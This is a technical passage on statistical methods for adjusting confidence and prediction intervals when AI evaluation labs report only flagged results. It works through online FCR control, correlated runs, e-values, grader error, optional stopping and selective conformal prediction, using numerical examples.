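Online FCR control removes the wait by treating the results as one open-ended sequence. Weinstein and Ramdas introduce the problem with the example of a company that tests a new drug every week and reports a 99% interval whenever the estimated effect is more than three standard errors above zero. If none of the drugs works, every reported interval is wrong. The chance of a report in any one week is about 0.13%, well below the permitted 1%. But the FCR for the record so far equals the chance that the company has reported at least one drug, which passes 1% in the eighth week and keeps rising towards certainty.

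Their method, LORD-CI, uses ordinary intervals at adjusted levels. The laboratory repeats three steps for each run:

1. Before seeing the result, fix the selection rule, the interval formula and the allowed chance of a miss, αᵢ for run i.
2. Look at the result and apply the selection rule.
3. If the rule selects the run, report its interval at level 1 − αᵢ.

After any number of runs T, the allowed chances must satisfy

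(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T) / max(1, number of reports so far) ≤ q.

The sum includes runs that the laboratory did not report, because each of them could have led to a wrong report.

One simple way to meet this condition is to treat the allowed chances as a budget. The laboratory starts with 5 percentage points and assigns half of what remains to each new run. The first report adds nothing to the budget, because the starting amount already allows for one report. Each later report adds another 5 points. Here is a sequence of six runs, with a threshold of 20 successes:

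| Run | Budget before | Allowed chance of a miss | Interval level | Successes | Reported | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50% | 97.50% | 14 | No | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 24 | Yes | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.63% | 99.38% | 11 | No | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.31% | 99.69% | 35 | Yes | 5.31 |
| 5 | 5.31 | 2.66% | 97.34% | 17 | No | 2.66 |
| 6 | 2.66 | 1.33% | 98.67% | 22 | Yes | 6.33 |

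After six runs, the allowed chances add up to 8.7 percentage points. Dividing by the three reports gives 2.9%, below the 5% limit. The interval is 13–35% for the run with 24 successes and 21–49% for the run with 35. If the run with 35 had come first, its interval would have been 24–46%, so the order of testing affects the width.

Weinstein and Ramdas prove that LORD-CI keeps the FCR at or below q after every run if the runs are independent and an earlier report never makes a later one less likely. A fixed threshold meets the second condition because each decision depends only on the run's own score. The rules may depend on which earlier runs were reported, but not on the earlier scores. A laboratory that lowered its threshold to 18 because the previous run had narrowly missed with a score of 19 would lose the guarantee.

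For selection rules that fail the second condition, they give a bound on a modified rate, the expected number of misses divided by the expected number of reports. This bound holds only if a record with no reports counts as one report in the denominator. Otherwise it would fail for a company that tested a single drug with no effect and reported it only when its interval excluded zero. Every report would be a miss, so the ratio would be 1.

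LORD-CI also allows a laboratory to use the interval itself to decide whether to report a run. For example, the laboratory could publish the adjusted interval only if it lay entirely above a danger level. In a simulation of 10,000 effects, most of them practically zero, Weinstein and Ramdas reported only the intervals that excluded zero. They reported about 133 on average, and the FCR was 3%, against a permitted 10%. The gap suggests that the intervals were wider than necessary.

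A long stretch without a flag makes the next reported interval much wider. Under the halving rule, ten runs without a report leave a budget of 0.005 points, and the eleventh run needs a 99.998% interval. The simulations used a sequence of allowances that shrinks more slowly and held back half the starting budget until the first report. Even with those settings and q = .05, a laboratory whose first flag came on its 40th run would need an interval of about 99.998%. For 24 successes, that interval would run from 6% to 42%, more than twice the width of the unadjusted one.

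The formula for rare flags still applies, and its denominator is the chance that at least one run has been reported so far. This chance approaches 1 as the sequence grows, if each run has some minimum chance of crossing the threshold. Dividing the same runs into many small batches would lose this benefit.

### Online methods for prediction intervals

LORD-CI also works for prediction intervals, which are meant to contain a future result rather than a fixed unknown quantity. Each time it flags a run, a laboratory could use LORD-CI to publish a range for the score on a repeat test.

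Later methods mostly choose which past cases to use when setting an interval's width, instead of only raising its level. *CAP* (2024) constructs prediction intervals for selected cases as they arrive and aims to control the FCR throughout. It also aims for selection-conditional coverage, the stricter standard that counts only reported cases. This is hard to achieve because earlier selections can affect both the current selection and the interval. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that a 2024 method lacks the selection-conditional coverage claimed for it, and proposes corrections.

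*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) instead studies the false coverage proportion, the actual share of misses among the selected cases in one sequence. In its electricity price example, the forecaster gives a prediction interval only when the previous price was below a set value. Methods that adapt their intervals over time without accounting for selection missed too often in these cases, while the version designed for selection stayed close to its target.

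Methods that adjust intervals based on past misses require observed outcomes. An electricity price forecaster soon sees the actual price, but a laboratory sees a repeat score only if it reruns the test, and it never observes a model's true success rate. These methods can therefore correct some prediction intervals but not confidence intervals around true success rates.

### The share of misses in a single report

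The FCR is an average over repetitions, so the share of wrong intervals in any particular report can differ from it. If the FCR is 5% and a report has four intervals, the share of misses in that report must still be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

When the runs are independent, the share of intervals that miss tends to be closer to its average in longer reports, but it still varies. In one of Weinstein and Ramdas's simulated records, 11 of 76 intervals missed, or 14.5%, although the method keeps the FCR at or below 10%. In another, 4.3% of the LORD-CI intervals missed, compared with an average of 2.8% over 10,000 repetitions.

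Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, gives a weak bound for a single batch. The chance that the share of reported intervals that miss is at least x is at most FCR/x. With an FCR of 5%, at most 10% of batches have misses in half or more of their reported intervals. If the laboratory always reports either four intervals or none, at most 20% of batches have any misses. But if only one batch in five leads to a report, these limits rise to 50% and 100% of the reports readers see.

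## What if runs are correlated, or repeated until one is flagged?

The proof behind the Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment assumes that runs are independent and that each interval has its stated coverage before selection. AI testing often violates both. Runs from one laboratory tend to share questions, base models, prompts and graders, and the laboratory may repeat or extend a run until it crosses the threshold.

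### How runs become correlated

Runs are dependent when their sampling errors are related, so that when one run scores above its true success rate, others tend to as well. Having similar true rates does not make runs dependent. Sharing questions does if the target is performance on the wider population of similar questions, because when the questions drawn are easy, every model tested on them scores too high. If the target is performance on those exact questions, the only sampling error comes from variation in the models' answers, which is usually independent between runs.

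*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise, and measures both for more than 100,000 pairs of models. The variance of the difference between two models' results on the same questions was usually about the same as the variance of one model's results, whereas it would be twice as large if the results were independent. If the two models have similar success rates, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores.

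Runs from a single developer are probably more strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and on a second leaderboard also between models with the same base architecture. A badly worded prompt can also lower several scores at once, and a lenient grader can raise them.

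Correlation can lower the false coverage rate (FCR) while making errors occur together. Suppose all 40 runs have a true rate of 12% and identical sampling errors. The laboratory then flags all 40 runs in 1.5% of rounds and none in the rest. With unadjusted 95% intervals, the FCR is only 1.5%, compared with 45% for independent runs, but all 40 intervals are wrong whenever the laboratory publishes.

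### Positive dependence and one-sided bounds

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2005 that their adjustment also works for dependent runs if they have positive regression dependence. This means that a higher score on one run never lowers the probability of meeting any requirement that higher scores can only help to meet, such as "at least three other runs have 20 or more successes". If the errors follow a joint normal distribution, the condition holds when no two runs are negatively correlated.

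The theorem also requires the direction of the interval to match that of the selection rule, as it does when a laboratory flags high scores and reports only lower bounds ("the true rate is at least 12%"). A lower bound misses the true rate when the score is too high. Under positive dependence, the other scores then tend to be high too, so the laboratory flags more runs and the miss is a smaller share of the reported intervals. Flagging more runs also allows each interval a larger chance of missing, which tends to raise the FCR, but the FCR provably stays at or below q.

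Upper bounds do not meet the theorem's requirement. An upper bound misses when the score is too low, and the other scores then tend to be low as well. The laboratory therefore tends to flag few runs, which makes the miss a larger share of the report. A laboratory can rely on the theorem to show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but not to show that a flagged model's capability is limited.

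An ordinary two-sided interval has a lower and an upper end, each with half the permitted chance of missing the true value. With q = .05, the theorem limits the lower ends' contribution to the false coverage rate to 2.5%, but the upper ends need the weaker limit for arbitrary dependence described below.

Shared questions, prompts and graders usually push scores in the same direction, so positive dependence is a reasonable assumption for most success rates. Head-to-head tests are an exception. When a grader picks the better of two models' answers, each win for one model is a loss for the other, so the errors in their win rates are negatively correlated.

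### Arbitrary dependence

If nothing is known about the dependence, the adjustment at level 1 − Rq/m guarantees only that

FCR ≤ q × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).

The sum comes from the worst arrangement of misses. When the laboratory reports k runs instead of k − 1, each interval's permitted chance of missing rises by q/m. In that arrangement, all of this extra chance falls in rounds with exactly k reports, where each miss counts as 1/k. Adding these amounts for every k from 1 to m, and then for all m runs, gives the bound.

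For 40 runs, the sum is 4.28, which raises the limit from 5% to 21%. For two-sided intervals under positive dependence, only the 2.5% for the upper ends is multiplied by the sum, so the limit is 2.5% + 4.28 × 2.5%, or about 13%.

The laboratory can bring the limit back to 5% by using the version of the adjustment for unknown selection rules, which divides the permitted chance of missing by 4.28. With four flagged runs, the confidence level rises from 99.5% to 99.88%, and the intervals extend 3.25 standard errors on each side instead of 2.81, which makes them 16% wider. The interval for the run with 24 successes changes from 12–36% to 10–38%. Bonferroni intervals are also valid under any dependence.

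This penalty is unnecessary if the number of reports is fixed. Suppose the laboratory always reports the four highest scores with 99.5% intervals. Across all 40 candidates, such intervals would miss at most 40 × 0.5% = 0.2 times on average. The four reported intervals are among those 40, so they also miss at most 0.2 times on average, and the FCR is at most 0.2/4 = 5%, however the runs depend on each other.

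The penalty may also be larger than necessary for most data. Xu and colleagues simulated a two-stage experiment in which the estimates were neither independent nor positively regression dependent. The ordinary adjustment kept the FCR below its limit in every setting they tried, although no theorem guaranteed this. With the penalty, the FCR was close to zero. The simulations cover one kind of dependence, so they do not rule out a higher FCR in AI testing.

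### Intervals built from e-values

Xu and colleagues avoid the penalty by building intervals from e-values. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against that hypothesis.

For a success rate, one way to calculate an e-value for a possible true rate θ is

E(θ) = (average probability of the observed results over all rates from 0 to 1) / (probability of the observed results if the rate is θ).

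For the run with 24 successes in 100 attempts, E(24%) is about 0.1, so the run is not evidence against a true rate of 24%. E(12%) is about 26, so the probability of this result, averaged across all rates, is about 26 times its probability at a true rate of 12%.

An e-value interval at level 1 − α contains every rate whose e-value is below 1/α. This cut-off is 20 at 95% and 200 at 99.5%. The e-value for 12% is between the two, so only the 99.5% interval includes 12%. By Markov's inequality, the e-value of the true rate reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so the interval has at least its stated coverage.

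The proof that the FCR is at most q requires no assumption about how the runs are related or how the laboratory chose which ones to report. If a reported interval at level 1 − Rq/m misses the true rate, the e-value of that rate is at least m/(Rq). The miss adds 1/R to the share of wrong intervals, and 1/R is at most q/m times that e-value. The expected e-value is at most 1, so each candidate run contributes at most q/m to the FCR, and all m runs together contribute at most q.

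The cost is width. These are the intervals for the run with 24 successes when the laboratory reports four runs out of 40:

| Method | Dependence allowed between runs | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adjustment | None (or positive, for lower bounds) | 12–36% |
| Adjustment with the 4.28 penalty | Any | 10–38% |
| Bonferroni | Any | 10–38% |
| E-values from the formula above | Any | 10–43% |
| E-values from Hoeffding's inequality | Any | 6–42% |

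The last row uses a general inequality that assumes only that each result lies between 0 and 1. Both e-value intervals are wider than those from the penalised adjustment, which already allows any dependence and any selection rule. E-values therefore do not help a laboratory that runs a fixed number of attempts and can use ordinary binomial intervals.

Xu and colleagues show that their method is never worse than the penalised adjustment when both start from the same e-value intervals. In a simulation using Hoeffding's inequality, its intervals were almost the same width as those from the ordinary adjustment for independent data. But they acknowledge that when an estimate's exact distribution is known, as with normal data, the narrowest intervals are not e-value intervals.

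They also compared the methods on 263 product experiments at Twitter, where each user contributed to several correlated measures. With a 10% limit on the FCR, e-values justified releasing the product change in 127 experiments, compared with 122 for the penalised adjustment. *More powerful multiple testing under dependence via randomization* (2023) adds a random draw to the procedure, which narrows the intervals and keeps the guarantee, but two analysts with the same data can then publish different intervals.

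### When a single interval is already wrong

All these methods start from intervals that are valid for a single run. They allow for dependence between runs but don't correct for dependence among attempts within a run.

Tests often contain groups of related tasks, such as variants of one problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a test's score was 2.7 percentage points when its 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. The usual 95% intervals stayed about as wide, and their coverage fell to 51%.

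The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of problems per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. For the templates, ρ was about 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.8 for groups of ten. But in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, code repositories accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results.

An extreme version of the running example shows how clustering affects the FCR. Suppose each run consists of ten tasks with ten attempts each, and the model either always or never solves a given task. It can solve 12% of the tasks in the wider population, so its true success rate is 12%. A run reaches 20 successes if it includes at least two solvable tasks, which has a probability of 34%. If the 100 attempts were independent, the probability of reaching 20 successes would be 1.5%.

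Suppose all 40 runs are like this, each with its own random tasks, and the laboratory applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment to normal-approximation intervals. The intervals for runs with two solvable tasks contain 12%, but those for runs with three or more do not. The FCR is 32% after the adjustment, even though the runs are independent and the laboratory followed the procedure correctly.

The error is hard to correct from the run itself. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard errors designed for clustered questions also gave poor coverage in small tests. Qiu got 85% coverage by resampling whole templates when there were ten, and 0% by resampling repositories when all 40 software tasks came from one repository. Estimating ρ from earlier results worked better, with 93% to 98% coverage for ordinary success rates in the clustered tests. Coverage fell as low as 76% for pass@16, which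 counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

Small samples cause problems even without clusters. If every attempt fails, the normal-approximation interval has zero width, as though the true rate were known to be exactly zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to compare interval methods for tests with fewer than 100 items and advises against the bootstrap, which builds intervals by repeatedly resampling the observed results. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely in small tests.

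Grader error shifts the whole interval. Many evaluations use a language model to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a grader by its sensitivity, the share of real successes it accepts, and its specificity, the share of real failures it rejects. The expected score is

true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

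If the true rate is 12% and both figures are 90%, the expected score is 10.8% + 8.8%, or 19.6%. Most of the increase comes from failures that the grader accepts, because failures far outnumber successes. A run with a true rate of 12% then crosses the threshold about half the time. More attempts make the interval more misleading. With 1,000 attempts, a typical 95% interval would run from about 17% to 22%.

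Lee and colleagues correct the score with a formula from medical screening:

corrected rate = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the run with 24 successes, the corrected rate is (0.24 − 0.10)/0.80, or 17.5%. Dividing by 0.80 makes the standard error 25% larger. The FCR-adjusted interval becomes 2.5–32.5% if the grader's error rates are known exactly. In practice the laboratory has to estimate them from human-graded examples, which adds uncertainty.

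It may also have to estimate them separately for each model. Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a grader on two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Applying a correction based on one model to both can reverse which model appears better. It can also make the errors of every run depend on the same faulty estimate.

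High agreement between the grader and people is not enough to remove these problems. Arawjo found that, for several common measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The recommended remedy is prediction-powered inference, which estimates the grader's bias from a small sample graded by people and corrects the results for it.

### Repeating a run until it is flagged

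Suppose a laboratory plans to test a model up to ten times, with 100 new attempts each time, and to stop and publish as soon as one run has 20 or more successes. It can treat the ten permitted runs as candidates (m = 10) and the published one as the only report (R = 1). The required confidence level is then 1 − .05/10, or 99.5%.

The laboratory must use m = 10 even if it stops after the third run crosses the threshold. It would have continued if the third run had scored lower, so any of the ten runs could have produced a false alarm. If the true rate is 12%, the chance of a flag within ten runs is 14%, and every unadjusted interval would miss the true rate. With 99.5% normal-approximation intervals, the FCR falls to about 0.6%.

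The calculation holds even if the ten runs are correlated, because the laboratory never reports more than one and the level is the same as for Bonferroni. This is useful if the laboratory reuses the same questions. As Wang points out, rerunning a test on fixed questions reveals prediction noise but not data noise, so all ten scores could be too high for the same reason. Each interval must still be wide enough to account for both kinds of noise.

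If the laboratory changes the prompt between runs, each run has its own true rate, and the published interval applies only to the prompt whose result crossed the threshold. If the laboratory sets no limit on the number of runs, m is undefined and the adjustment does not apply. It could instead use an online method such as LORD-CI.

### Adding attempts to the same run

A laboratory might instead keep extending one run. After 100 attempts and 18 successes, it could add more attempts, check the success rate after each one, and stop when it reaches 20%. This is called optional stopping. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval guarantees coverage only for a number of attempts fixed in advance, and may lose it when the stopping point depends on the results. Raising m cannot fix this, because the adjustment assumes that each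 candidate's interval is already valid.

The harm from adding attempts until a score is flagged depends on the stopping rule. With a fixed threshold of 20% and a true rate of 12%, unlimited extra attempts raise the chance of a flag from 1.5% to only 2.1%, because the score tends to move back towards 12% as attempts accumulate. All of the resulting intervals still miss the true rate. More generally, under the normal approximation, unlimited checking against a fixed threshold can raise the chance of publishing a 95% interval that is too high from 2.5% to 5%.

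Continuing until the interval itself supports a claim is much worse. Suppose the laboratory stops when the lower end of the 95% interval is above 12%, then claims that the model's true rate exceeds 12%. If the true rate is exactly 12%, the chance of a false claim is about 10% with ten equally spaced checks. With no limit on the number of attempts, the laboratory is certain to make the claim eventually, because the running score will at some point rise more than 1.96 standard errors above the true rate.

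A confidence sequence is designed for repeated checking. It gives an interval after every attempt, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%. The laboratory can stop whenever it likes, and the last interval still has at least 95% coverage.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that divides the permitted chance of error, δ, among all possible numbers of attempts. After n attempts, the interval extends √(log(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the score, where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), which sums to δ over all n. With δ = .05 and 100 attempts, the interval extends 26 percentage points each way, so a score of 24% has an interval of 0–50%.

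The e-values defined earlier for success rates give a narrower confidence sequence. If the attempts are independent and the true rate is constant, the true rate's e-value has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the run continues. For 24 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% interval is 12–39%, compared with 16–32% for an ordinary interval. *CELEUS* (2026) also builds confidence sequences for language model evaluations from e-values, and chooses which examples to score to shrink the intervals faster.

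*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach. The method starts with a prior distribution over possible success rates, updates it with each result, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. The updated distribution depends only on the prior and the results, so the reason for stopping does not change it. But the resulting interval is reliable on average over success rates drawn from the prior, which does not guarantee 95% coverage for every true rate. A model with a true rate just below a danger level could produce misleading intervals far more than 5% of the time if the laboratory stopped when the result looked alarming.

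Confidence sequences based on e-values can also be adjusted directly for selection. Xu and colleagues show that the interval when a run stops is an e-value interval, so the laboratory can use the level 1 − Rq/m without correcting for dependence. If it extends each of 40 runs for as long as it likes and reports four, a reported run that stops with 24 successes in 100 attempts gets a 99.5% interval of 10–43%. The ordinary FCR-adjusted interval is narrower, but it requires the laboratory to fix the number of attempts in advance.

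## How can an interval for a future result be adjusted for selection?

After flagging a run, a laboratory may observe a related result, such as the model's score on a repeat test or in a trial graded by human experts. The binomial formulas used so far can give a prediction interval for that result only if the two results differ solely because of sampling error. The formulas do not account for an automated grader that accepts wrong answers, or for experts who apply stricter criteria. Conformal prediction instead sets the interval's width by measuring how far past predictions were from the results that followed.

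Suppose a laboratory scores every run automatically, and human experts later grade some of the runs. The laboratory wants to publish a range for the expert score alongside each flagged automated score. This example is hypothetical, and the closest published work concerns individual texts. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts conformal intervals around a language model's ratings of texts, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) does the same with several language models as judges.

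### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set, here n past runs for which the laboratory has both scores, and has four steps:

1. Choose a rule for predicting the expert score from the automated score. The simplest rule predicts that the two will be equal. A laboratory could also fit a statistical model, using other past runs that it keeps out of the calibration set (hence "split").
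2. For each run in the calibration set, calculate the gap between the predicted and the actual expert score, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new run, extend the interval by this gap on either side of the prediction.

With 199 past runs, the position is 0.95 × 200 = 190. If the 190th smallest gap is 8 percentage points, a new run with an automated score of 24% gets an interval of 16–32%.

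The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. If the new run is exchangeable with the 199 past ones, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a ranking of all the gaps. It therefore has a 190/200 chance of being among the 190 smallest, in which case the interval contains the expert score. The gaps don't have to follow a bell curve, and the prediction rule doesn't have to be accurate. A poor rule gives wide intervals, but their coverage is still at least 95%.

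### What selection does to the guarantee

The 95% coverage is an average over all runs, flagged or not. If a laboratory flags 5% of its runs, the guarantee would hold even if every flagged result fell outside its interval, as long as all the other results fell inside theirs.

Gaps are likely to be larger among flagged runs. Luck or lenient grading is more likely to have raised a high automated score than a typical one. Scores near zero also vary less. For a model with a true success rate of 3%, the difference between two tests of 100 attempts has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 at a true rate of 30%. A calibration set of mostly low scores therefore gives intervals that are too narrow for high scores.

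Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, measured how much selection reduced interval coverage on a dataset of 4,251 house prices. In each of 500 repetitions, they drew 1,500 houses and divided them equally between training a prediction model, calibrating the intervals and testing them. They reported intervals only for houses whose predicted price was above a threshold chosen by a clustering method. The intervals had a nominal coverage of 90%, but they contained the actual price for only 61.5% of the reported houses.

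### Raising the confidence level

The Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment carries over to conformal intervals with little change:

1. Apply the selection rule to the automated scores of the m new runs.
2. For each reported run, find R-min as before, by varying that run's automated score.
3. Build the conformal interval at level 1 − R-min × q/m, using the whole calibration set.

With a fixed threshold and four flagged runs out of 40, the level is again 99.5%. For 199 past runs, the position in the ranking is 0.995 × 200 = 199, so the largest gap in the calibration set determines the width.

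The original proof does not cover this case because all the intervals use the same calibration set. If that set happens to have unusually small gaps, every interval will be too narrow. Bao and colleagues proved separately that the false coverage rate (FCR) stays at or below q if the past and new cases are independent draws from the same population and if the selection threshold does not depend on the calibration set. A fixed threshold of 20 successes meets the second condition, as does a rule that reports the four highest new scores. The condition fails if the laboratory chose the threshold by checking which past scores the experts had confirmed.

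As with confidence intervals, the width depends on how many runs the laboratory reports, and not on whether flagged runs really have larger gaps.

### Calibrating on flagged runs only

Bao and colleagues propose a more direct solution, selective conditional conformal prediction (SCOP). If flagged runs have different gaps from other runs, the laboratory can measure the gaps among past runs that would also have been flagged:

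1. Apply the threshold to the automated scores of both the new runs and the past runs.
2. Discard every past run that falls below it.
3. Calculate the gaps for the remaining past runs.
4. Build an ordinary 95% conformal interval from those gaps for each flagged new run.

Suppose 19 of the 199 past runs had automated scores of 20 or more. The position is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the largest of the 19 gaps sets the width. The table uses invented gaps to compare the methods:

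| Method | Past runs used | Gap that sets the width | Interval for 24 successes | Interval for 35 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | All 199 | 190th smallest: 8 points | 16–32% | 27–43% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | All 199 | Largest: 17 points | 7–41% | 18–52% |
| SCOP | 19 flagged | Largest of the 19: 14 points | 10–38% | 21–49% |

In this example, the 17-point gap came from an unflagged run, perhaps one where the automated grader missed many successes. SCOP excludes this gap because that kind of error doesn't affect flagged runs.

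With a fixed threshold, a flagged new run is still exchangeable with the flagged past runs, so the ranking argument applies to them as it did to the full set. Bao and colleagues proved that each reported interval then misses the result with probability at most 5%, given that the laboratory reported the run, and that the FCR is also at most 5%. The runs must again be independent draws from one population. The threshold can depend on the scores only if it treats past and new runs alike, as when the laboratory flags the top 10% of all past and new runs combined.

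A rule that reports the four highest new scores treats new and past runs differently, because only new runs set the threshold. To correct for this, the laboratory uses the fifth-highest new score as the cut-off for past runs. If that score is 17, the laboratory keeps past runs with 18 or more successes, because any of them would have made the top four if it had replaced a reported run. For thresholds that depend on past outcomes, Bao and colleagues prove only that the FCR is close to its limit, under further assumptions.

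The house-price test included three selection rules. Each cell gives the share of reported intervals that missed, followed by their average width in millions:

| Houses reported | Unadjusted | Benjamini–Yekutieli | SCOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of predicted prices | 24.8% (0.67) | 7.6% (1.31) | 8.9% (1.23) |
| Upper group found by clustering | 38.5% (0.67) | 6.4% (1.87) | 8.6% (1.69) |
| Those a statistical test put above 0.6 million | 33.6% (0.67) | 4.9% (3.13) | 8.0% (1.58) |

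For the clustering rule, SCOP raised coverage from 61.5% to 91.4%. SCOP and the Benjamini–Yekutieli method both kept misses below the permitted 10%, but SCOP's intervals were narrower. The difference was greatest for the statistical test, where the Benjamini–Yekutieli intervals were about twice as wide as SCOP's. That test uses the calibration outcomes, so neither method's exact guarantee described above applies to it.

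Selection can also make unadjusted intervals too wide. Bao and colleagues found this when they predicted how strongly drugs bind to their targets and reported only the drug-target pairs with high predictions. The unadjusted intervals contained the true value more often than required, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment widened them further. SCOP narrowed the intervals because the prediction errors for the selected pairs were smaller than average. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a threshold calls for wider intervals, and has to check the gaps between predicted and actual results among flagged runs.

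### Swapping past runs with new ones

Some selection rules have no single threshold to apply to past runs. Suppose experts have 40 hours for grading, runs take different amounts of time to grade, and the laboratory chooses the set of runs with the highest total score that the experts can grade in that time. Whether it chooses a given run also depends on the scores and grading times of all the others.

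Jin and Ren handle such rules with a method called JOMI (joint Mondrian conformal inference). For each reported run, the laboratory goes through the calibration set and asks whether each past run would have been selected in its place:

1. Swap the past run with the reported run, so that the past run joins the new runs and the reported run joins the calibration set.
2. Apply the selection rule again.
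3. Keep the past run if the rule selects it in its new position.
4. After testing every past run, build a conformal interval from the gaps of those that remain, known as the reference set.

With a fixed threshold, JOMI keeps the flagged past runs and gives the same interval as SCOP. It also matches SCOP's interval for a rule that reports the highest k scores.

JOMI has an advantage under the earlier rule, which reports every run with 20 or more successes, or only the highest if any run reaches 40. When four runs qualified and none reached 40, the Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment required 99.875% intervals, but JOMI can use 95% intervals. Its reference set includes past runs with 20 to 39 successes, because each would have been one of four reported runs. It excludes a past run with 45 successes, because that run would have been reported alone.

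Whether to keep that last run depends on the guarantee the laboratory wants. If it keeps every past run that would have been reported, JOMI provides selection-conditional coverage (coverage among reported cases only) of at least 95%. Jin and Ren show that this does not always control the FCR, because the chance of a miss can be higher when few intervals are reported together. If the laboratory also requires the swap to leave the number of reported runs unchanged, which excludes the run with 45 successes, coverage is at least 95% for each possible number of reports, and the FCR is at most 5%.

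JOMI requires that the new run be exchangeable with the past runs, given the other new runs, and that the selection rule not depend on the order of the past runs. Under these conditions, its coverage is at least 95%. If no two gaps are equal, coverage exceeds 95% by at most the average of 1/(1 + the size of the reference set). A reference set that always had 99 runs would therefore give coverage between 95% and 96%.

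The selection rule may also use past outcomes, but this takes more computation because the swap puts the reported run into the calibration set before anyone knows its expert score. The laboratory therefore has to repeat the steps for every score the experts could give. With 100 attempts, there are only 101 possible scores. The scores that pass can form two separate ranges, although this was rare in Jin and Ren's drug-target experiments.

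They tested a budget rule like the one above on drug-target pairs and on hospital data used to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care. In both tests, unadjusted intervals missed too often among the selected cases, while JOMI's coverage was close to the stated level.

Selection-conditional coverage, unlike the FCR, remains meaningful when a laboratory has only one candidate run or seldom flags anything. But it is an average over all flagged runs, whereas a confidence interval is meant to have its stated coverage for every possible true rate. If one flagged run in 50 is a false alarm, a 95% prediction interval could miss the expert score for every false alarm and still meet its guarantee. Common false alarms will widen the interval, because their large gaps will appear in the calibration set.

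### How many past runs are needed?

A conformal interval has to include every possible score if the required position in the ranking is beyond the last gap. With 18 past runs, the position for a 95% interval is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 gaps. A useful 95% interval therefore requires at least 19 past runs, and a 90% interval at least nine.

For SCOP and JOMI, these must be past runs that would have met the selection rule. If a laboratory flags 5% of its runs, it needs about 19/0.05 = 380 past runs to obtain 19 flagged ones. The Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment can use unflagged runs too, but its higher confidence level requires more of them. The totals are almost the same:

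| Share of runs flagged | Level for Benjamini–Yekutieli | Past runs needed for that level | Past runs needed to find 19 flagged ones, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 199 | 190 |
| 5% | 99.75% | 399 | 380 |
| 2.5% | 99.875% | 799 | 760 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 1,999 | 1,900 |

The figures in the last column are averages. If each run has a 5% chance of being flagged, a set of 380 past runs will contain fewer than 19 flagged runs almost half the time. About 530 runs would give a 95% chance of at least 19.

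The methods differ greatly in how much expert grading they require. The Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment needs an expert score for every past run in the calibration set. With a fixed threshold, SCOP uses automated scores to find the flagged runs and needs expert scores only for those. At a 5% flagging rate, a laboratory would need 399 expert-graded trials for Benjamini–Yekutieli and 19 for SCOP. With SCOP, it would have to grade every flagged run or a random sample of them, since grading only the most striking ones would be another selection. If the target is a repeat test with the same automated grader, no expert grading is needed, and the laboratory could rerun its past tests to get the outcomes.

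Nineteen cases are enough for a finite interval, but the interval is unstable because the largest gap alone sets its width. The 95% coverage is an average over the calibration sets the laboratory might have had. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) uses a known exact formula to describe how coverage varies between calibration sets. With 19 flagged runs, the formula gives a 14% chance that the intervals' long-run coverage will be below 90%. The standard deviation of the coverage is 4.8 percentage points with 19 flagged runs and 2.2 with 99.

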